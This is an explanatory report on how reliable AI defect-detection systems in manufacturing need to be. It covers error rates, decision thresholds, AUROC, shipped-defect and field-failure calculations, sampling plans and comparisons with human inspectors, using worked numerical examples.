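# Reliability requirements for AI defect detection in manufacturing

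## How automated inspection works and how it errs

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to decide whether a manufactured part meets its specification. Car makers, electronics firms and textile mills use it. Older systems compare each image with a template or with tolerances an engineer has set. Newer systems use models that learn from example images what good and defective parts look like. In many plants, human inspectors still do this work, alone or alongside a machine.

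Any inspection, human or automated, can accept a defective part, which may then reach a customer, or reject a good part, which the factory must then re-inspect, repair or scrap. A reliability requirement limits how often these errors can happen, and a manufacturer who wants to take inspectors off the line needs evidence that the system stays within those limits.

### A part's path through the station

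Krishnaraj and Chopade (2026), in *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion*, describe a station that Bosch in India uses in series production to check fuel injector needles. A needle is a small polished metal part with a sealing line near its tip. A motorised fixture rotates it under an LED bar light, stopping every 20 degrees. At each of the 18 positions, one camera photographs the seat (the end with the sealing line) and another photographs the shaft, which makes 36 images per needle. The station takes this many because a reflection on polished metal can hide a flaw at one angle that is clearly visible at the next.

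No model can catch a defect that leaves no trace in the image, so lighting limits what automated inspection can find. Defects appear dark on a bright background in brightfield lighting and bright on a dark background in darkfield lighting (Vision Systems Design, *Lighting setup aids web inspection of rolled steel*). One arrangement is often not enough. Krassnig and Gruber (2025), in *ISP-AD*, needed three for a screen-printed decorative car part: brightfield for scratches in the transparent top layer, darkfield for printing errors, and light shone through the part for pinholes. Glare can also hide a defect or produce a mark that resembles one, so the set-up in *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025) has the parts inside a tent that diffuses the light.

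At the Bosch station, the images then go to two models. The seat model performs segmentation, marking the pixels that belong to each suspected defect. It also assigns each one a category, such as tip damage, with a confidence between 0 and 1, and the software discards everything below 0.50. The shaft model only sorts whole images into good and bad.

After detecting possible defects, the software applies ten written rules, which the engineers took from Bosch's existing quality standards, to classify the needle as OK or not OK. It ignores any seat detection of 8 by 8 pixels or less. On most of the lower seat, it tolerates a grinding mark of up to 40 by 30 pixels, but it rejects the needle for more than five tolerable marks in one image, or for two on the sealing line. It rejects a needle for shaft defects only if at least three of the 18 images look bad.

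On many lines, a person still makes the final decision on rejected parts. *Design and Development of a Robust Tolerance Optimisation Framework* (Kogileru, McBride and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for circuit boards, in which the machine flags whatever lies outside tolerance and an inspector then examines each flagged item and either confirms the defect or clears it. This recovers good parts that the machine rejected, but it does not catch defective parts that the machine accepted, because the inspector never sees them. Only a further check on accepted parts, such as a later electrical test or a random sample, could find those.

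### Two kinds of model

Both Bosch models are supervised, meaning they learned from images that people had labelled. Annotators outlined the defects in 2,621 images of the seat, covering eight categories. People labelled each of the 7,933 shaft images as good or bad. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as possible.

Labeled images of defects are hard to collect because a well-run process produces few defects, and some kinds hardly ever occur. Bosch, for example, had 1,099 seat images of delamination but only 27 of grinding at the neck. Training data also can't include kinds of defects that nobody has seen yet. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls supervised detection "closed-set" because it covers only the categories in its training data.

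A one-class detector needs no examples of defects because it trains only on images of good parts. It scores how far a new image departs from those images. Many papers call such models unsupervised. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, consider that misleading, because knowing that every training image shows a good part is a kind of label.

In principle, a one-class detector can flag a new kind of defect. Krassnig and Gruber note that, because it has no examples of what separates a defect from harmless variation, it may reject good parts whose appearance legitimately varies and overlook faint defects. Missing or wrongly assembled components are also difficult because the detector must register the absence of something normal, which Baitieva and colleagues point out requires some analysis of the whole image. Krassnig and Gruber combine the two approaches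 by training a supervised model on artificial defects drawn onto images of good parts, then adding real defects as production supplies them.

### PatchCore, a one-class detector

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, a widely used one-class detector. PatchCore starts with a neural network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. It leaves this network unchanged and uses it only to turn images into numbers.

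Each layer of the network converts the image into a grid, with a list of numbers (a feature vector) in every cell. Early layers capture generic detail such as edges. The last layers have lost much of the information about position and suit ImageNet's categories better than a factory's, so PatchCore uses two middle layers. It averages each cell with its neighbours, typically in a three-by-three block, so that small shifts in the part's position matter less. This produces one vector for each small patch of the image.

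PatchCore does this for all the good training images and stores the vectors in a memory bank. In the version that *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) uses, one image yields 784 patches, so 250 good images yield 196,000. To keep the search fast, PatchCore thins the bank, sometimes to 1% of its size. It repeatedly keeps the patch farthest from those already kept. This preserves the range of normal appearances, including rare ones that random thinning could remove.

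When a new part arrives, PatchCore cuts its image into patches in the same way and measures the distance from each patch to the nearest one in the bank. The largest of these distances becomes the score of the whole image:

s* = max over patches p of ( min over bank entries m of ‖p − m‖ )

If a scratch touches one patch out of 784, the other 783 have close matches in the bank, and averaging all the patch distances would hide the scratch. Using the maximum distance as the score ensures that the scratch still registers. The full method then raises the score when the nearest bank entry is itself unusual. The patch distances, laid out in their original positions, also form a map of where the suspected defect lies, which can be used for segmentation.

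This design can miss defects in two ways. If the ImageNet network produces nearly the same numbers for a defective patch as for a good one, the distance stays small. Roth and colleagues name this dependence on features learned from ImageNet as the method's main limitation. If the training images accidentally include a defective part, its patches enter the bank as normal, and later defects that look the same can score low.

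### The four outcomes

Counting inspection errors requires a definition of a defect. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) defines a defect as any failure of a unit to meet specified requirements, and a defective unit as one with at least one defect. A visible scratch that the specification allows is therefore not a defect, and a model that rejects the part because of it is wrong.

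A part is either good or defective, and the inspection either accepts or rejects it. The table shows the four possible outcomes for a hypothetical batch of 100,000 parts, of which 1,000 are defective.

| | Inspection accepts | Inspection rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Part is defective | Miss (false negative): 20 | Correct rejection (true positive): 980 |
| Part is good | Correct acceptance (true negative): 94,050 | False reject (false positive): 4,950 |

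The *incoming defect rate* is the share of parts that are defective when they reach inspection, here 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. The *miss rate* is the share of defective parts that the inspection accepts, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. One minus the miss rate is the detection rate, known as recall in machine learning. The *false reject rate* is the share of good parts that the inspection rejects, here 4,950 out of 99,000, or 5%. On circuit-board lines, false rejects are known as false calls.

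The two error rates have different denominators, so when defects are rare, most rejected parts can be good. In the example, about five in every six of the 5,930 rejected parts are good. Overall accuracy is of little use as a measure, because a station that accepted every part without looking would reach 99%, compared with 95% here.

An *escape* is a defective part that passes inspection and is shipped. A miss becomes an escape unless a later check finds it. A part can also escape after the model correctly detects the defect, if the acceptance rules filter out the detection or the reviewing inspector wrongly clears the rejected part. The miss rate that matters to a customer is therefore the rate for the model, rules and people combined. Only some escapes fail in use, and working out how many takes a separate calculation.

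Defects also differ in severity, and the Department of Defense's standard sorts them into three classes. A critical defect is likely to endanger people who use, maintain or depend on the product, or to stop a major item such as an aircraft from doing its job. A major defect is likely to cause failure or make the product materially less usable. A minor defect is not likely to do either. The military has since withdrawn the standard, but its civilian descendants remain in force, as Vandenbemden recounts in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, and ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) still has a special provision for critical classes. If critical defects are few and hard to see, a system that misses 2% of all defects could miss a much higher share of the critical ones.

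### The decision threshold

A score turns into a verdict only through the decision threshold, the score above which the model rejects a part. Take ten good parts with scores of 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 23 and 31, and five defective ones with scores of 19, 27, 34, 40 and 52. (These numbers are also invented.)

| Threshold | Defective parts accepted | Good parts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 10 |
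| 25 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| 32 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

Lowering the threshold catches more defects but also rejects more good parts. As long as the scores of defective and good parts overlap, no threshold avoids both missed defects and false rejects. A better model or better lighting can reduce the overlap.

Someone must therefore choose where to set the threshold, and *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) sets out a simple procedure. For a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the score below which 5% of the known defective parts fall, and the false rejects are counted as the good parts that score above it. For a target false reject rate, the threshold is set from the good parts' scores instead, and the misses are counted as the defective parts that score below it.

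Factories with hardly any defective parts have to set the reject threshold using good ones. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) gives a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. The inspection system scores 150 good parts not used in training, and the 142nd-lowest score becomes the threshold. With 95% confidence, the false reject rate on further good parts of the same kind will then be at most 10%. Eight of the 150 parts, about 5%, may score above the threshold, and the gap between 5% and 10% allows for an unlucky sample. A limit of 1% at the same confidence would take at least 299 good parts.

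This guarantee covers only false rejects. When a threshold is set using only good parts, the miss rate is unknown until someone runs defective parts through the station.

The guarantee also stops holding under distribution shift, a difference between the images used to build a model and those it processes in use. A new lamp, a different supplier's metal or a slightly rotated camera can shift all the scores while the threshold stays the same. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) reports that glare and shadow in the factory caused problems, and that the developers had to add and reposition lights and take new training images.

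### AUROC

Researchers often compare models without choosing a threshold. They plot the detection rate against the false reject rate at every possible threshold. The plot is the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 1 means every defective part scores higher than every good part, and random scores would give 0.5.

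The AUROC for the fifteen parts above can be calculated by comparing each of the five defective parts with each of the ten good ones, which makes 50 pairs. The defective part with score 19 scores below three good parts, and the one with score 27 scores below one. The defective part scores higher in the other 46 pairs, so the AUROC is 46/50, or 0.92. This figure is the same for all three rows of the threshold table.

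A second model might give nine of the ten good parts lower scores than any defective part, but score the tenth above four of the five defective ones. Four pairs are again in the wrong order, so the AUROC is again 0.92. This model can catch every defect while rejecting only one good part in ten, whereas the first model has to reject three to do the same. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) raises the related objection that models with equal AUROC can differ in how precisely the threshold must be placed.

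AUROC also gives the same weight to every misranked pair of defective and good parts, whether the pair would lead to a missed defect or a false reject. Baitieva and colleagues observe that in production a missed defect costs far more. AUROC is convenient for ranking models in research, but Deng argues that a factory needs to know the threshold it will use and both error rates at that threshold. The factory cannot work these out from the AUROC alone.

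## Calculating field failures from a model's miss rate

The number of defective parts that reach customers depends on how often the inspection misses a defect, how often it rejects a good part, and how many parts were defective before inspection. A model's miss rate alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the parts it passes are good enough to ship.

### From the miss rate to shipped defects

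Let p be the incoming defect rate, m the miss rate and f the false reject rate. A share p of all parts is defective, and the inspection accepts a share m of those, so accepted defective parts make up pm of production. Good parts make up 1 − p, and the inspection accepts a share 1 − f of them. The factory ships both groups, which gives:

shipped defect rate = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

This calculation assumes that the factory scraps every rejected part and ships every accepted one. Other arrangements need different formulas. Case, Bennett and Schmidt derived formulas for the outgoing defect rate under nine policies in which a factory inspects a sample of its output and then sorts or replaces bad parts. Their formulas account for both missed defects and false rejections.

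In a batch of a million parts with an incoming defect rate of 1%, 10,000 are defective and 990,000 are good. Model A misses 2% of defective parts and falsely rejects 1% of good ones. Model B misses 30% and falsely rejects 0.2%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective parts accepted | 200 | 3,000 |
| Good parts rejected | 9,900 | 1,980 |
| Total errors | 10,100 | 4,980 |
| Accuracy | 98.99% | 99.50% |
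| Parts shipped | 980,300 | 991,020 |
| Shipped defect rate | 204 ppm | 3,027 ppm |

Model B is more accurate but ships 15 times as many defective parts. Because good parts outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1, a small drop in the false reject rate raises accuracy more than a large increase in the miss rate lowers it.

The same thing happens with real data. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, trained models to re-check solder joints that an older inspection machine had flagged. About 99% of those flags were false calls. A dummy model that cleared every joint was 99.2% accurate, which beat four of the five trained models. Pfab and Rothering therefore set targets that a factory would care about. The model should clear at most 1% of the true defects and spare the operators at least 40% of the false calls.

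### From shipped defects to field failures

The expected number of field failures is the number of escapes multiplied by the probability that an escape fails in service. That probability varies from one product to another. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) gives a hypothetical example of non-destructive evaluation (inspection that leaves the item intact) in which an item with a flaw above the critical size has a 1.7% probability of failure. At that rate, Model A's 200 escapes would cause 3.4 field failures and Model B's 3,000 would cause 51.

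Items that meet the specification can fail too. In Bismut and Straub's example, the probability of this is 0.058%, partly because some items have flaws just under the critical size. Among Model A's 980,100 good shipped parts, that would add about 570 failures. The totals would then be about 572 for Model A and 624 for Model B, a difference of 9%, although their miss rates differ fifteenfold. A manufacturer who looked only at total returns would hardly notice that Model B was missing nearly a third of the defects, so someone has to examine the returned products and separate escapes from other failures.

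The defects a model misses can also be more or less likely to cause a failure than those it catches. If the model misses mostly small scratches, they may be less harmful than the average defect. But a hairline crack can be as hard to see as a small scratch and far more dangerous.

### Working back from a target

A manufacturer often starts with a limit on shipped defects, perhaps from a customer contract or a regulator, and needs to know what miss rate would meet it. Solving the formula for m, with t as the target, gives:

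m = t(1 − p)(1 − f) / (p(1 − t))

For a target of 10 ppm and a false reject rate of 1%, the highest allowable miss rates are:

| Incoming defect rate | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.019% |
| 1% | 0.098% |
| 0.1% | 0.99% |
| 0.01% | 9.9% |

To meet the target at an incoming defect rate of 1%, the inspection can miss only about one defective part in a thousand. Model A misses twenty in a thousand, so it would meet the target only if the incoming rate fell to about 0.05%. Model B would meet it only at about 0.003%.

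When defects are rare, the shipped rate is close to p times m, so cutting the defect rate tenfold helps as much as cutting the miss rate tenfold. Improving the process may be cheaper, especially since proving a miss rate of 0.1% takes thousands of known defective parts. The table's figures apply only if the miss rate stays the same as the process improves. If engineers first eliminate the causes of large, obvious defects, the remaining defects will be harder to see, and the model's miss rate will rise.

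### Limits by severity class

A single limit for all defects lets good performance on harmless ones hide poor performance on dangerous ones. Suppose that the 10,000 defective parts consist of 100 with critical defects, 1,900 with major defects and 8,000 with minor ones, and that the manufacturer sets a separate limit for each class. (The split, the limits and Model A's results by class are all invented.)

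| Severity class | Defective parts made | Limit on shipped parts | Highest miss rate | Model A's misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 100 | 1 ppm | 1% | 20 (20%) |
| Major | 1,900 | 50 ppm | 2.6% | 40 (2.1%) |
| Minor | 8,000 | 500 ppm | 6.1% | 140 (1.8%) |

Model A still misses 200 parts, or 2% of the defective parts, and its escape rate of 204 ppm is well under the combined limit of 551 ppm. It meets the limits for major and minor defects but lets through 20 times as many critical defects as allowed. If half of the critical escapes, 5% of the major ones and 0.1% of the minor ones fail in service, critical defects cause 10 of the roughly 12 field failures, though they make up a tenth of the escapes.

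Many manufacturers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide which defects need the strictest control. Engineers list the ways a part or process can fail and rate each one from 1 to 10 on three scales: how severe the effect is, how often the cause occurs, and how likely the existing checks are to miss it. A detection rating of 1 means near-certain detection, and 10 means little or no chance of it.

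The traditional next step is to multiply the three ratings, but the result can mislead. A severe failure rated 9, 3 and 4 scores 108, the same as a mild one rated 3, 4 and 9. Newer practice in the car industry uses a lookup table that gives severity the most weight. In both versions, the detection rating is a rank that a team agrees on. A rating of 4 does not mean twice the miss rate of a rating of 2, and the rating cannot be used in the shipped-defect formula. FMEA can show that a critical defect needs a better check, but the manufacturer still has to set and test a miss rate for it.

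### Setting the threshold by cost

When the consequences are mainly financial, a manufacturer can choose the decision threshold that costs least. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle that each item should get the classification with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class it could belong to.

Let π be the probability that a particular part is defective, given its image. Accepting the part costs π times the cost of an escape, on average. Rejecting it costs 1 − π times the cost of a false reject. Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice as long as:

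π ≤ cost of false reject / (cost of escape + cost of false reject)

If an escape costs $500 and a false reject costs $5, the station should reject any part with more than a 5/505, or about 1%, chance of being defective. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the same rule for deciding whether to approve a whole manufacturing process.

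Most models do not output that probability. A PatchCore score, for example, is a distance. To use the rule, an engineer must find out how often parts with a given score turn out to be defective at the factory's real incoming defect rate. In a test set that is half defective, parts with a middling score will be defective far more often than parts with the same score on the line.

The cheapest threshold depends on the incoming defect rate, p. The station should reject a part if a defective part is more than (1 − p)/p × (cost of false reject / cost of escape) times as likely as a good part to produce its score. With the same costs, this ratio is 0.99 at an incoming rate of 1% and 9.99 at a rate of 0.1%. The cheapest threshold therefore rises as the incoming rate falls, which increases the miss rate but reduces false rejects.

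The cost of an escape must include the chance that it does harm. In Bismut and Straub's example, a failure costs 800 times as much as a repair, but only 1.7% of flawed items fail, so leaving a flaw unrepaired costs as much as about 14 repairs on average. They calculate an expected cost per item of 0.94 repairs with no inspection, 0.70 with inspection at an arbitrarily chosen threshold, and 0.65 at the best threshold. Inspection at the arbitrary threshold provided most of the savings, and switching to the best threshold cut the remaining cost by another 7%.

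The same reasoning can compare two complete systems. Model A makes 2,800 fewer misses than Model B but 7,920 more false rejects, so it is cheaper if an escape costs more than about 2.8 times as much as a false reject (7,920/2,800). At an incoming defect rate of 0.1%, the break-even ratio rises to about 28.5. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), which compares models that look for power-line damage in drone photographs, gives a general formula for the break-even point. The formula adds a term for the cost of having a person judge images that a model declines to judge. Leaving out this cost would favour a model that declines often.

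Researchers who choose a threshold without mentioning costs still imply a ratio between the cost of an escape and the cost of a false reject. Maximising accuracy treats the two as equally costly. Maximising balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of good parts accepted, treats an escape as 99 times as costly as a false reject when the incoming defect rate is 1%. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) chose thresholds by balanced accuracy, and for the best method they ranged from 0.42 to 0.78 depending on which images were in the validation set. The paper warns against using them as factory settings. A nut sorter that only pre-screens for a later check can tolerate more false rejects than one that makes the final decision.

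Costs are a poor guide for critical defects because it is hard to assign a monetary value to an injury. It is safer to set a maximum miss rate for critical defects first, then choose the cheapest threshold that meets it.

### What an acceptance quality limit guarantees

Buyers often check a delivery by drawing n parts from a lot, counting the defective ones, and accepting the whole lot if the count is at most c. The acceptance quality limit (AQL) is the highest average defect rate the buyer will tolerate over a continuing series of lots.

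A common sampling plan for an acceptance quality limit (AQL) of 1% tests 125 parts from a lot and accepts the lot if no more than three are defective. If the true defect rate is exactly 1%, the lot passes 96% of the time, so a supplier who keeps to the limit will have few lots rejected. Any one sample protects the buyer much less, because a lot with 3% defective parts still passes 48% of the time, and one with 5% passes 12% of the time. An accepted lot can therefore have more than 1% defective parts, and the AQL does not entitle the supplier to knowingly ship lots with 1% defective parts.

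Such plans also cannot confirm parts-per-million quality. An AQL of 1% is 10,000 ppm. Lots from Model A (204 ppm) and Model B (3,027 ppm) would both pass this plan more than 99.9% of the time.

These percentages assume that whoever inspects the sample makes no mistakes. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) points out that the standard plans make this assumption. For a single inspector who does make mistakes, it cites an earlier correction that replaces the true defect rate p with the rate the inspector would report, p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

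*A Study on Overestimating a Given Fraction Defective by an Imperfect Inspector* (Yang and Chang, 2014) gives realistic error rates from a Korean maker of LCD backlights, where an inspector had an estimated miss rate of 4.5% and a false reject rate of 0.86%. To that inspector, a lot with 1% defective parts would appear to have 1.8%. Its chance of passing inspection would fall from 96% to 81%, so the supplier would have about 15 more acceptable lots rejected in every 100.

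### The Williams–Brown formula

Chip makers faced a similar problem decades ago, because no practical test can check a complex chip for every possible fault. In 1981, Williams and Brown published a formula that relates the defect level of the shipped chips, DL, to the yield Y (the share of chips made without a fault) and the test coverage T (the share of possible faults that the test can detect):

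DL = 1 − Y^(1 − T)

*Defect Level vs. Yield and Fault Coverage* (Nakamura, Savir and Fujiwara, 2005) gives the derivation. Suppose a chip has n possible faults, each with the same small probability q of occurring. The chip is fault-free only if none of them occurs, so Y = (1 − q)^n. A chip that passes the test has none of the covered faults, but it could still have any of the n(1 − T) uncovered ones. The chance that it has none of those is (1 − q)^(n(1 − T)), which equals Y^(1 − T). The defect level is the remaining probability, 1 − Y^(1 − T).

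With a yield of 90% and coverage of 95%, the formula gives 1 − 0.9^0.05, or 5,254 ppm. The shipped-defect formula with p = 10%, m = 5% and f = 0 gives a slightly higher figure, 5,525 ppm, because the miss rate is measured per faulty chip, while coverage is measured per fault. The test has two chances to reject a chip with two faults, so 95% coverage of faults catches slightly more than 95% of faulty chips.

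The derivation assumes that faults are equally likely and independent, that the test always detects a covered fault, and that it never rejects a good chip. Real faults tend to cluster, so a bad chip often has several. Agrawal, Seth and Agrawal (1982), in *Fault Coverage Requirement in Production Testing of LSI Circuits*, measured the effect on a chip with about 25,000 transistors and a yield of 7%. They tested 277 chips and recorded where in the test sequence each one first failed. The first test pattern covered 5% of the faults, yet 41% of the chips failed it. The results fitted an average of about eight faults per bad chip, and on that basis 80% coverage would be enough to keep the defect level at 1%, compared with the 99% coverage required by an older formula.

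de Sousa (2000), in *On Defect Level Estimation and the Clustering Effect*, extended the theory to allow for different degrees of clustering. Under Williams and Brown's assumptions, a process with 80% yield needs 99.955% coverage to reach 100 ppm. de Sousa calculated that strong clustering can raise the share of faults that may go untested about tenfold. That comparison holds the average number of faults per chip constant, and clustering then also improves the yield. If the yield stays at 80%, the same model gives a factor of about 2.6.

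Coverage, T, is a reason for caution when applying the formula to visual inspection. Chip designers calculate T from a list of modelled faults, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a casting or a weld can look wrong. A supervised model may catch every defect in its training categories and none outside them. Defect clustering also helps little when the typical defective part has only a single faint scratch.

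Nakamura and colleagues also considered that the tester itself can break down. In their example, a test circuit built into the chip covers 95% of faults when it works and 40% when it is faulty. Allowing for this raises the defect level from 5,254 to 5,569 ppm, an increase of 6%. They found that the effect grows as coverage approaches 100%, and the same is true of a camera station. Suppose a station misses 0.1% of defects when its lens is clean and 60% when it is dirty, and the lens is dirty 1% of the time. Its average miss rate is then 0.7%, seven times the rate measured with a clean lens.

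### Two inspections in series

A second inspection of every part the first one accepts lowers the miss rate, because a defective part then escapes only if both inspections miss it. If the two inspections' errors are independent, the combined miss rate is m₁ × m₂. The false reject rate rises to 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂), because a good part must pass both inspections.

Suppose an inspector with the error rates that Yang and Chang report checks every part that Model A accepts. If the inspector's misses are independent of the model's, the inspector overlooks 4.5% of the 200 remaining defective parts, or nine parts. The calculated shipped defect rate drops from 204 ppm to about 9 ppm, which meets the 10 ppm target. The false reject rate rises from 1% to 1.85%.

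However, assuming that the inspector's errors are independent of Model A's is a strong assumption. If the inspector overlooks half of the defective parts that Model A missed, because the same faint marks are hard for both to detect, 100 defective parts remain and the defect rate among shipped parts is 103 ppm.

*Repeated Inspections*, an undated note on a statistical engineering website, calls it a widespread misconception that two inspections with 90% detection must together detect 99%. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 defective parts have obvious defects, which an inspection misses 1% of the time, and 100 have faint ones, which it misses 91% of the time. The inspection misses 9 obvious and 91 faint defects, or 10% in total. A second, identical inspection of the accepted parts would leave about 83 defects, almost all of them faint. The combined miss rate is 8.3%, although multiplying 10% by 10%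 gives 1%. The chance errors in the two inspections were unrelated, but both inspections were more likely to miss the same parts.

The note also argues that repeated inspection does not improve detection at all, which is true only if the second inspection misses every defect the first one missed. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) modelled human inspectors mathematically and concluded that two do better than one, although detection gets worse at each successive stage as fewer defects remain. The method of combining the two inspectors' verdicts changed performance by only 5% to 10%.

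Two models that receive the same photograph are unlikely to miss defects independently, since neither can find a defect that the lighting doesn't show. A different camera angle or light source should help more than a second model, and an electrical or leak test may help even more because it does not rely on appearance. The only way to know how much a second check helps is to run the same defective parts through both checks and count how many both miss.

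Taking several views of a part has similar effects. Krishnaraj and Chopade rejected a fuel injector needle if any of its images looked defective. This caught all 104 defective needles in the test but also rejected 57.6% of the good ones. Further decision rules reduced the false rejects to 10.9%. A test with 104 defective needles is too small to prove a miss rate near 0.1%. Maisano and colleagues find the same trade-off with several inspectors. Requiring all of them to approve a part makes sampling plans excessively strict unless false rejects are very rare. Otherwise, a majority vote works better. Each extra check also takes time, so *Impact of inspection errors on performance measures* sets the number of repeat inspections with a cost calculation that includes both kinds of error and the price of inspecting.

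Reviewing rejected parts increases the number of missed defects. Model A rejects 9,800 defective parts and 9,900 good ones. If the same inspector reviews them all and wrongly clears 4.5% of the defective ones, 441 more defects ship. The review recovers nearly all the good parts, but it raises escapes from 200 to 641 and the shipped defect rate to about 647 ppm. A real reviewer may do better or worse, since half of these parts are defective and the backlight inspector's error rates came from a different task. Even so, a manufacturer who counts only the model's misses could overlook most of the escapes.

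### Inputs that are usually unknown

Before production starts, a manufacturer rarely knows any of these inputs precisely. For Model A, with a 1.7% chance that an escape fails, doubling each input in turn gives:

| Input doubled | Shipped defect rate | Field failures from escapes, per million parts made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 204 ppm | 3.4 |
| Incoming defect rate, to 2% | 412 ppm | 6.8 |
| Miss rate, to 4% | 408 ppm | 6.8 |
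| False reject rate, to 2% | 206 ppm | 3.4 |
| Chance that an escape fails, to 3.4% | 204 ppm | 6.8 |

The false reject rate has little effect on field failures, although it greatly affects the factory's costs. The other three inputs are multiplied together, so if each could be half or twice its assumed value, the expected number of field failures could be anywhere from 0.4 to 27.

The station's reject rate can be a very poor estimate of the incoming defect rate, because the station rejects a share p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f of all parts. Model A rejects 1.97%, almost twice the true defect rate, and Model B rejects 0.90%, slightly less than the true rate. Managers at the Korean backlight maker suspected that their customer's inspector always overstated the defect rate, and tested this by mixing known good and bad units. Yang and Chang proved that an inspector with fixed error rates will overstate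 the defect rate whenever the true rate is below f/(f + m). For the inspector in that trial, this threshold is 16%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the inspector would reject 0.95% of the units, nearly ten times the true rate.

If m and f are known, a manufacturer can correct the observed reject rate Q:

p = (Q − f) / (1 − m − f)

For Model A, this correctly turns 1.97% back into 1%. But if the engineers think f is 1.5% when it is really 1%, the estimate is 0.49%. When most rejects are false, a small error in f causes a large error in the estimate, so it is safer to have someone examine the rejected parts and count the real defects.

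The miss rate is harder to estimate because it depends on which defects occur. Bismut and Straub show that measured detection and false alarm rates are strictly valid only for the mix of defects in the test. In the example with obvious and faint defects, the miss rate was 10% when 10% of the defects were faint. If 30% of the defects in production were faint, the same inspection would have a miss rate of 28%.

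A model's miss rate can also change with time. Two of Pfab and Rothering's models met the 1% limit on average when tested on data from the same period as their training data. On later data from the same line, their average miss rates ranged from 5% to 15%. A manufacturer who had put 1% into the formula would have underestimated the escapes among re-checked joints by a factor of 5 to 15.

Pfab and Rothering also point out that such an error could persist because, once people stop checking the items that a model clears, nobody produces the labels that would reveal its misses. They suggest checking a random sample, but at Model A's 204 ppm, an inspector would need to examine about 49,000 accepted parts to expect ten escapes among them. With a false reject rate of 0.86%, the inspector would also flag about 420 good parts, so each flagged part would need a more reliable second test to confirm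 it as an escape.

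## Experiments on human inspectors

The formulas for escapes apply to people as well as models. An automated station usually has to do at least as well as the inspection it replaces, so a manufacturer needs to know how many defects its inspectors miss and how many good parts they reject. Some plants keep no records that show either. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) describes a workflow in which inspectors looked at an image of each part and typed their verdict into a spreadsheet, with no consistent way to compare inspectors.

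### Published error rates

Researchers have studied visual inspection since the early 20th century. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the typical error rate at 20% to 30%, a range taken from a 1975 book chapter. Only very simple accept-or-reject tasks have error rates as low as about one in a thousand. Judi See's *Visual inspection* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2012), a review of research since the 1950s, found the same range. According to her *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014), the review also found that misses are more common than false rejects, that no defect is so obvious that every inspector catches it, and that detection varies over time.

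An overall error rate can mix misses with false rejects, so it cannot go into the shipped-defect formula. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) later measured the two separately, testing 82 inspectors from US nuclear weapons sites on 140 parts, with eight kinds of defect among them. The inspectors missed 15% of the defective parts and rejected 35% of the good ones.

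According to the 2014 plan for the experiment, the parts were small foil tabs from components that matter for both detonation and safety. As participants, See recruited people who had inspected parts routinely for at least a year, and trained them on the task to 90% accuracy. They judged 100 tabs, then 40 that an earlier inspector had been unsure about. They took about a minute per tab to give a verdict, rate their confidence and name any defects. In the preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some defect types to 90% for others, so the average miss rate is a poor guide to the rate for any particular defect.

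On a line with an incoming defect rate of 1%, inspectors with these error rates would let through 1,500 defective parts and reject 346,500 good ones of every million parts inspected. The shipped defect rate would be about 2,330 ppm, better than the hypothetical Model B (3,027 ppm) but far worse than Model A (204 ppm). See gives an industry average detection rate of 80% and notes that the weapons inspectors did only slightly better, with an unusually high scrap rate.

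The experiment also tested whether a second inspector could help by re-examining the parts the first was unsure about. This was neither effective nor efficient. One likely reason is that an inspector who never notices a defect can be quite confident that the part is good, so the second inspector never sees it.

Re-examining every accepted part might do more, at least for visible defects. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, note that people looking for a letter T among Ls reliably miss 5% to 10% of the Ts, although each is plain to see. They cite earlier work in which these errors were largely random. Missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it again, so a second look can catch such errors.

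### People and machines on the same parts

Drury and Sinclair, in *Human and machine performance in an inspection task* (1983), gave inspectors 162 metal cylinders and then ran the same cylinders through a prototype inspection machine. They plotted the machine's receiver operating characteristic curve for each of four fault types. Each inspector's pair of error rates is a single point on the plot. If that point lies above the curve, the machine cannot match the inspector's detection rate without rejecting more good parts.

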